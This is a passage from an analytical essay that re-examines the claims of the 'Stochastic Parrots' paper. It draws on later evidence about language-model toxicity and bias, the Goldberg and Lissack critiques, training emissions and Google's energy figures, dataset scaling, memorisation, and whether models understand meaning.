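A year after Dean's email, Google researchers were still finding toxic output in their own models. *GLaM* (2021) reports that even after a mild prompt, at least one of the model's continuations was very likely to strike most reviewers as toxic. It adds that one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for a product. These figures show how much toxicity there is for mitigation to remove, but they don't measure how well mitigation works.

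Two other studies from 2021 found that detoxification had side effects of the kind Bender and her co-authors had feared from word filters. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu and colleagues, applied several of the methods to GPT-2. The treated models became worse at predicting text in general, and their performance fell more on African American English than on the English of white writers. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl and colleagues at Google's sister company DeepMind, found that simple methods reduced toxicity scores but made models worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups. When text from the detoxified models still scored as highly toxic, human raters often disagreed, which suggests that the scorer was flagging harmless text.

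Developers now rely heavily on training with feedback, in which people or other models rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best evidence that this reduces bias comes from tests that ask about stereotypes openly. One widely used test, BBQ, describes two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and asks which of them struggles with a phone. When the text does not say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Claude Opus 4 had a bias score close to zero on such questions, according to its system card, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in 2025. Developers can therefore train a model not to rely on a stereotype when a question plainly invites one, which the methods of 2020 had not achieved for models that answer general questions.

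The best evidence on the other side comes from indirect tests for bias, like those of Gonen and Goldberg (2019). In the *Nature* paper *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the people who had written it. In hypothetical criminal cases where the only evidence was the defendant's words, the models convicted about 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. Training with human feedback had made the models' answers to direct questions about Black people more positive, but it had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

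Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, adapted a psychological test of implicit bias. They asked eight models, all trained to avoid open prejudice, to match words with names or groups, such as assigning words about home and work to "Julia" or "Ben". They also asked the models to make related decisions, such as which of two people should lead which workshop. The answers followed familiar stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. This supports the argument in "Stochastic Parrots" that auditors miss biases they have not thought to look for. But the task makes a model choose between two people, which ordinary requests seldom do, and developers have since replaced the models the team tested.

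## Whether the case against ever larger models held up

Two critics published objections in January 2021, around the time the final version of "Stochastic Parrots" came out. One was Yoav Goldberg, who had co-written the 2019 study showing that gender bias survives debiasing. His *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) endorsed most of the paper's content but objected to the question in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Goldberg argued that the harms "do not grow or shrink with size". A small model can also learn from bad text, repeat its slurs and waste energy. He feared the public would conclude that small models were safe.

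Gebru answered on social media that she and her co-authors count the amount of training text as part of a model's size, as the paper states. Goldberg replied that they had still shown only that more text does not guarantee quality or diversity, not that it does harm. A reader commenting on his post argued that size also matters because the largest models need so much hardware that few people can study their faults, whereas researchers could examine a model with 100 parameters exhaustively.

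Goldberg also called the paper politically one-sided. He took it to say that models should reflect the world as the authors think it should be. He thought a model that faithfully reflects its training text, slurs included, is also legitimate, for example for historians or for software that detects abuse. He later added that if the authors only meant to warn careful users, he had few objections. This milder reading fits the paper better, since the paper criticises developers for discarding pages that contain "bad words". Another commenter objected that web text is not a neutral record of the world, and that GPT-3 had learned from it to link Muslims with violence. Goldberg answered that he wanted models to reflect their data, whether or not the data described the world accurately, and conceded that current models probably failed even at that.

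The other critic, the philosopher of science Michael Lissack, was harsher. In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), based on the December draft, he argued that "Stochastic Parrots" presented advocacy as research and listed drawbacks without benefits. He also listed twelve assumptions that he thought it left unstated, including that an action is fair only if it also benefits the people who are worst off, and that nothing can ever offset environmental damage.

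Lissack has a point about values. Whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to suffer environmental harm from English-language models is a moral question that measuring emissions cannot answer. But he also compares the authors to Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented data, though they did not invent any. They also say openly that they are making recommendations. Another of Goldberg's commenters noted that researchers who assume bigger models are better seldom declare that assumption either.

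Lissack agreed with Dean about efficiency, writing that the draft discussed no efforts to make models, chips or machines more efficient. But MIT Technology Review reported that the draft did mention efforts to shrink models. Lissack also wrote that huge environmental improvements were on the way, but the one study he cited was about hardware for grouping data into clusters.

### Emissions from training

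The environmental argument in "Stochastic Parrots" holds only if emissions rise as developers build larger models, even with better chips and cleaner electricity. Early evidence was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 machine-learning models spanning nine years, found no consistent rise in emissions within each type of task, and emissions from translation models had fallen since 2019.

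Several developers have since published figures for their own models, including Meta in *Llama 2* (2023) and Google in *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024). Meta's documentation for Llama 4 is available from NVIDIA. Outside estimates for models whose developers disclose less come from Morand, Névéol and Ligozat's *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the research group Epoch AI.

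| Models | Year | Training emissions (tonnes CO2e) | Who estimated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 2023 | 539 | Meta |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 15,000 | Morand and colleagues |
| Gemma family | 2024 | 131 | Google |
| Gemma 2 family | 2024 | 1,248 | Google |
| Llama 3 family | 2024 | 11,390 | Meta |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 2025 | 1,999 | Meta |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 or 154,000 | Stanford HAI; Epoch AI |

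These figures are not strictly comparable. About a fifth of the GPT-4 estimate comes from manufacturing the hardware. Most of the other estimates cover only the electricity for the main training run, although Morand and colleagues cite research showing that trial runs can make up at least half of a model's total footprint. The two estimates for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI's assumes 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity from natural gas. Even the lower estimate is about 130 times the 552 tonnes for GPT-3.

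The two Llama 4 models are a newer example of how parameter counts can mislead about emissions. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters and Scout about 109 billion, but training Maverick emitted 645 tonnes and training Scout 1,354, mainly because Meta trained Scout on far more text. Both models are sparsely activated and use 17 billion parameters for each piece of text. The comparison supports Goldberg if "size" means parameters, but Gebru if it includes training data. Meta's total also leaves out the emissions from training Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used to help train Maverick. "Stochastic Parrots" had raised this kind of concern about distillation.

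Across many models, though, training energy tends to rise with parameter count. Morand and colleagues estimated the energy used to train 234 notable AI systems and found that energy per parameter fell only slightly as models grew. So the paper's premise that environmental impact scales with size is a fair description of the general trend, but size is a poor way to estimate any particular model's impact.

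In *Llama 2*, Meta partly defends the large totals by arguing that releasing a trained model openly saves other companies from repeating the work. Open release also helps researchers with small budgets, who, "Stochastic Parrots" warned, would be shut out by high costs. They can study and adapt models they could not afford to train, although they still have no say in what goes into them.

### The forecast that emissions would "plateau, then shrink"

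In 2022 Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would "at first plateau and then shrink" before the end of the decade if the whole field adopted four practices. They said that choosing efficient designs, such as sparse models, cut computation by a factor of 5 to 10. Purpose-built chips would improve performance per watt by a factor of 2 to 5, and efficient cloud data centres would save another factor of 1.4 to 2. Training where electricity is clean would cut emissions by a further factor of 5 to 10.

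As evidence, they measured Google's own energy use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Machine learning accounted for between 10% and 15% of the total each time, even though Google was using it more. But Google's total energy use was rising every year, so a stable share meant that machine learning's energy use was still rising and had not plateaued. The measurements showed only that efficiency had kept it growing at about the same rate as the rest of the company's energy use.

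Google's later figures fit the forecast less well, even though the company had pioneered the four practices. Google and its parent, Alphabet, used 15.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy in 2020 and 44.0 TWh in 2025, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. Gross emissions from the electricity they bought rose from 5.9 million tonnes, as given in Google's *Environmental Report 2021* (2021), to 15.1 million, and net emissions rose from 0.9 million to 2.8 million tonnes.

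Google emphasises a more favourable comparison, between a 2% fall in its operational emissions in 2025 and a 37% rise in its electricity demand. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Kate Brandt (2026), its chief sustainability officer, says this proves that Google can grow without emitting more. But the 2% is a net figure, and S&P Global (2026) reports that the share of carbon-free electricity at Google's data centres slipped from 66% to 65%. Brandt also acknowledges that Google is building AI infrastructure faster than grids are becoming cleaner, and that its suppliers' emissions grew by 25%. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), the company's total emissions rose by 18%, the largest annual increase it has reported, mainly because of manufacturing AI chips and servers.

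The 2022 forecast excluded manufacturing. Patterson and colleagues did warn that making computing equipment was probably a bigger climate problem than running machine learning, but they meant equipment of every kind, including 1.7 billion mobile phones a year.

Google's totals don't separate training from search, video or the computing it rents to other companies, so they can't show directly whether the forecast was right. The study by Morand and colleagues is a more direct test. They found that the energy and emissions of individual training runs grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025, even though chips became much more efficient. They also recalculated the emissions as if electricity had become 25% cleaner every year from 2019. That would have cut emissions per kilowatt-hour by more than four fifths by 2025, but the upward trend remained.

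They had enough information for only about a quarter of the systems in their database, and they put BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes when published estimates were 50 to 80. Errors of that size matter little when growth is by factors of hundreds. Patterson and Dean can still say that the field never met their condition, since xAI, for one, used gas power, and that the decade has four years left. But there is no sign of a plateau yet, and "Stochastic Parrots" was closer to the truth about the direction of emissions.

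### Energy per prompt

Dean's side has a better case on efficiency itself. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), which Dean and Patterson co-wrote, puts the energy for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory around them 0.06, and idle backup machines and data-centre overheads 0.02 each. Counting only what narrower studies include would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google also reported that the energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

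Outside researchers, including Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, objected that the study left out the water used to generate the electricity and reported only net emissions. These objections are fair, but they do not affect the energy figure of 0.24 watt-hours. That figure is a median, so half of all prompts use more energy, and a few very long ones could use far more without changing it. It also excludes training and the generation of images and video. Google cautions that it is an estimate for one point in time and will change as models and users' habits do.

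A company's total energy use can rise even as each prompt uses less, if people send many more prompts or request harder tasks. Economists call this a rebound effect when the efficiency itself encourages the extra use. Morand and colleagues suspect a rebound effect in training models, because developers with more efficient chips have tended to run larger jobs that use more energy overall. This is a correlation, though, and competition between companies might have led to larger models anyway.

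The Gemini figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt reveals little about Google's total electricity use. The company's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global, an increase of 38.4%, or nearly 12 TWh. It would take more than 130 billion extra prompts a day, or about 16 for every person on Earth, to account for that increase. Most of the growth must therefore have come from something else, such as training, longer tasks, video or cloud customers. Users can reasonably stop worrying about the energy used by a single short question, but the Gemini figure does not rebut "Stochastic Parrots", which is about the impact of the whole enterprise.

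### More data, more harm?

Goldberg had asked for evidence that more training data does harm, and some has since appeared. *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, compared two public collections of captioned images from the web, one with 400 million pairs of images and captions and the other with about 2 billion. The researchers used software to detect hateful text in samples of the captions, and found that the rate was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. The rise is modest and may reflect how the collectors filtered each set as well as its size.

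A 2024 follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested how models trained on the two collections labeled photographs of faces. Training on more data made the larger models 65% more likely to label a Black man a criminal, but made the smaller models 20% less likely to do so. The harm in this case depended on size, though less regularly than either Goldberg or "Stochastic Parrots" had suggested. Both studies concern images with captions, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

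The evidence is clearer that larger models copy more of their training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took four models of different sizes, trained on the same text, and gave them the beginnings of passages from it to see whether they would continue them word for word. In their tests, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages the models reproduced by 19 percentage points. Models were also more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times, so removing duplicates reduces copying. The effect of size is the best counterexample to Goldberg's claim that none of the harms grows with size. The harm is serious for anyone whose private details or copyrighted work ended up in the training text.

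Smaller datasets also have problems. A commenter on Goldberg's post cited a German credit dataset, often used in fairness research, that has only 1,000 entries. It is very unlikely to show what happens when Sorbs, a Slavic minority of about 60,000 people in Germany, apply for loans. The commenter added that choosing text by hand replaces accidental bias with the bias of whoever chooses it.

Bender and colleagues had advised developers to document their training text carefully instead of taking in everything on the web, but most did the opposite. Google trained its 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on 6 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, although the Gemma model has a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Google describes this text as mostly English "web documents, mathematics, and code". OpenAI did not explain in its technical report on GPT-4 how it had assembled the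 training data. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is much less documentation than Bender and colleagues had recommended.

One counterexample is Dolma, a collection of about 3 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published with a description of its sources and the software used to filter it. It suggests that developers can document very large collections, at least by recording where the text came from and what they removed. Nobody can read 3 trillion tokens, so this kind of documentation would still miss problems that no one had thought to search for. How much of that risk to accept is again a question of values.

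### The "garden path"

"Stochastic Parrots" had also asked whether rising test scores were leading researchers "down the garden path", because models might be exploiting cues in the questions. As a prediction about what such systems could do, this warning was wrong. If exploiting cues fully explained the scores, the models should fail at hard problems whose answers nobody has written down. But by December 2026 language models had proved theorems that had been open for decades, with no existing proofs to copy, and were writing much of the code at the leading AI companies. Software had also checked some of these proofs line by line, so confidence in them did not rest only on human readers, who tend to read meaning into fluent text.

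It is harder to tell how much of this progress came from scale. Two results from 2022 show that size alone was not enough. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter model using the same amount of computation for training, because it was trained on about four times as much text. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

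From 2024, developers also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to favor the attempts that succeed. They let models work through a problem at length before answering, and gave them tools, such as one for running code. These methods fit the paper's advice to look beyond ever larger models. But developers applied them to models already trained on trillions of words, and the strongest results came from systems that took enormous computing power to build. Scale was probably necessary for these results but not sufficient. It is impossible to know whether the approaches the authors thought were neglected would have done as well with the same money.

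The later methods also complicate Bender's argument that form alone cannot teach meaning. A model trained on the results of running programs is learning from something besides the form of text. Bender has not changed her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines", and she maintains that good performance on a task is not evidence of understanding.

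Other writers have tried to separate the parts of Bender's claim. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, accepts many of the paper's ethical concerns but considers the claim about meaning either irrelevant or wrong. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the claim is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the claim clearly. That seems right. If "understanding" requires something like conscious experience or an intention to communicate, then producing a proof, however difficult, does not show that a model has it, and Bender's position is not refuted. But on that definition, her position gives no reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task, although the warning about the garden path had seemed to imply that it would.
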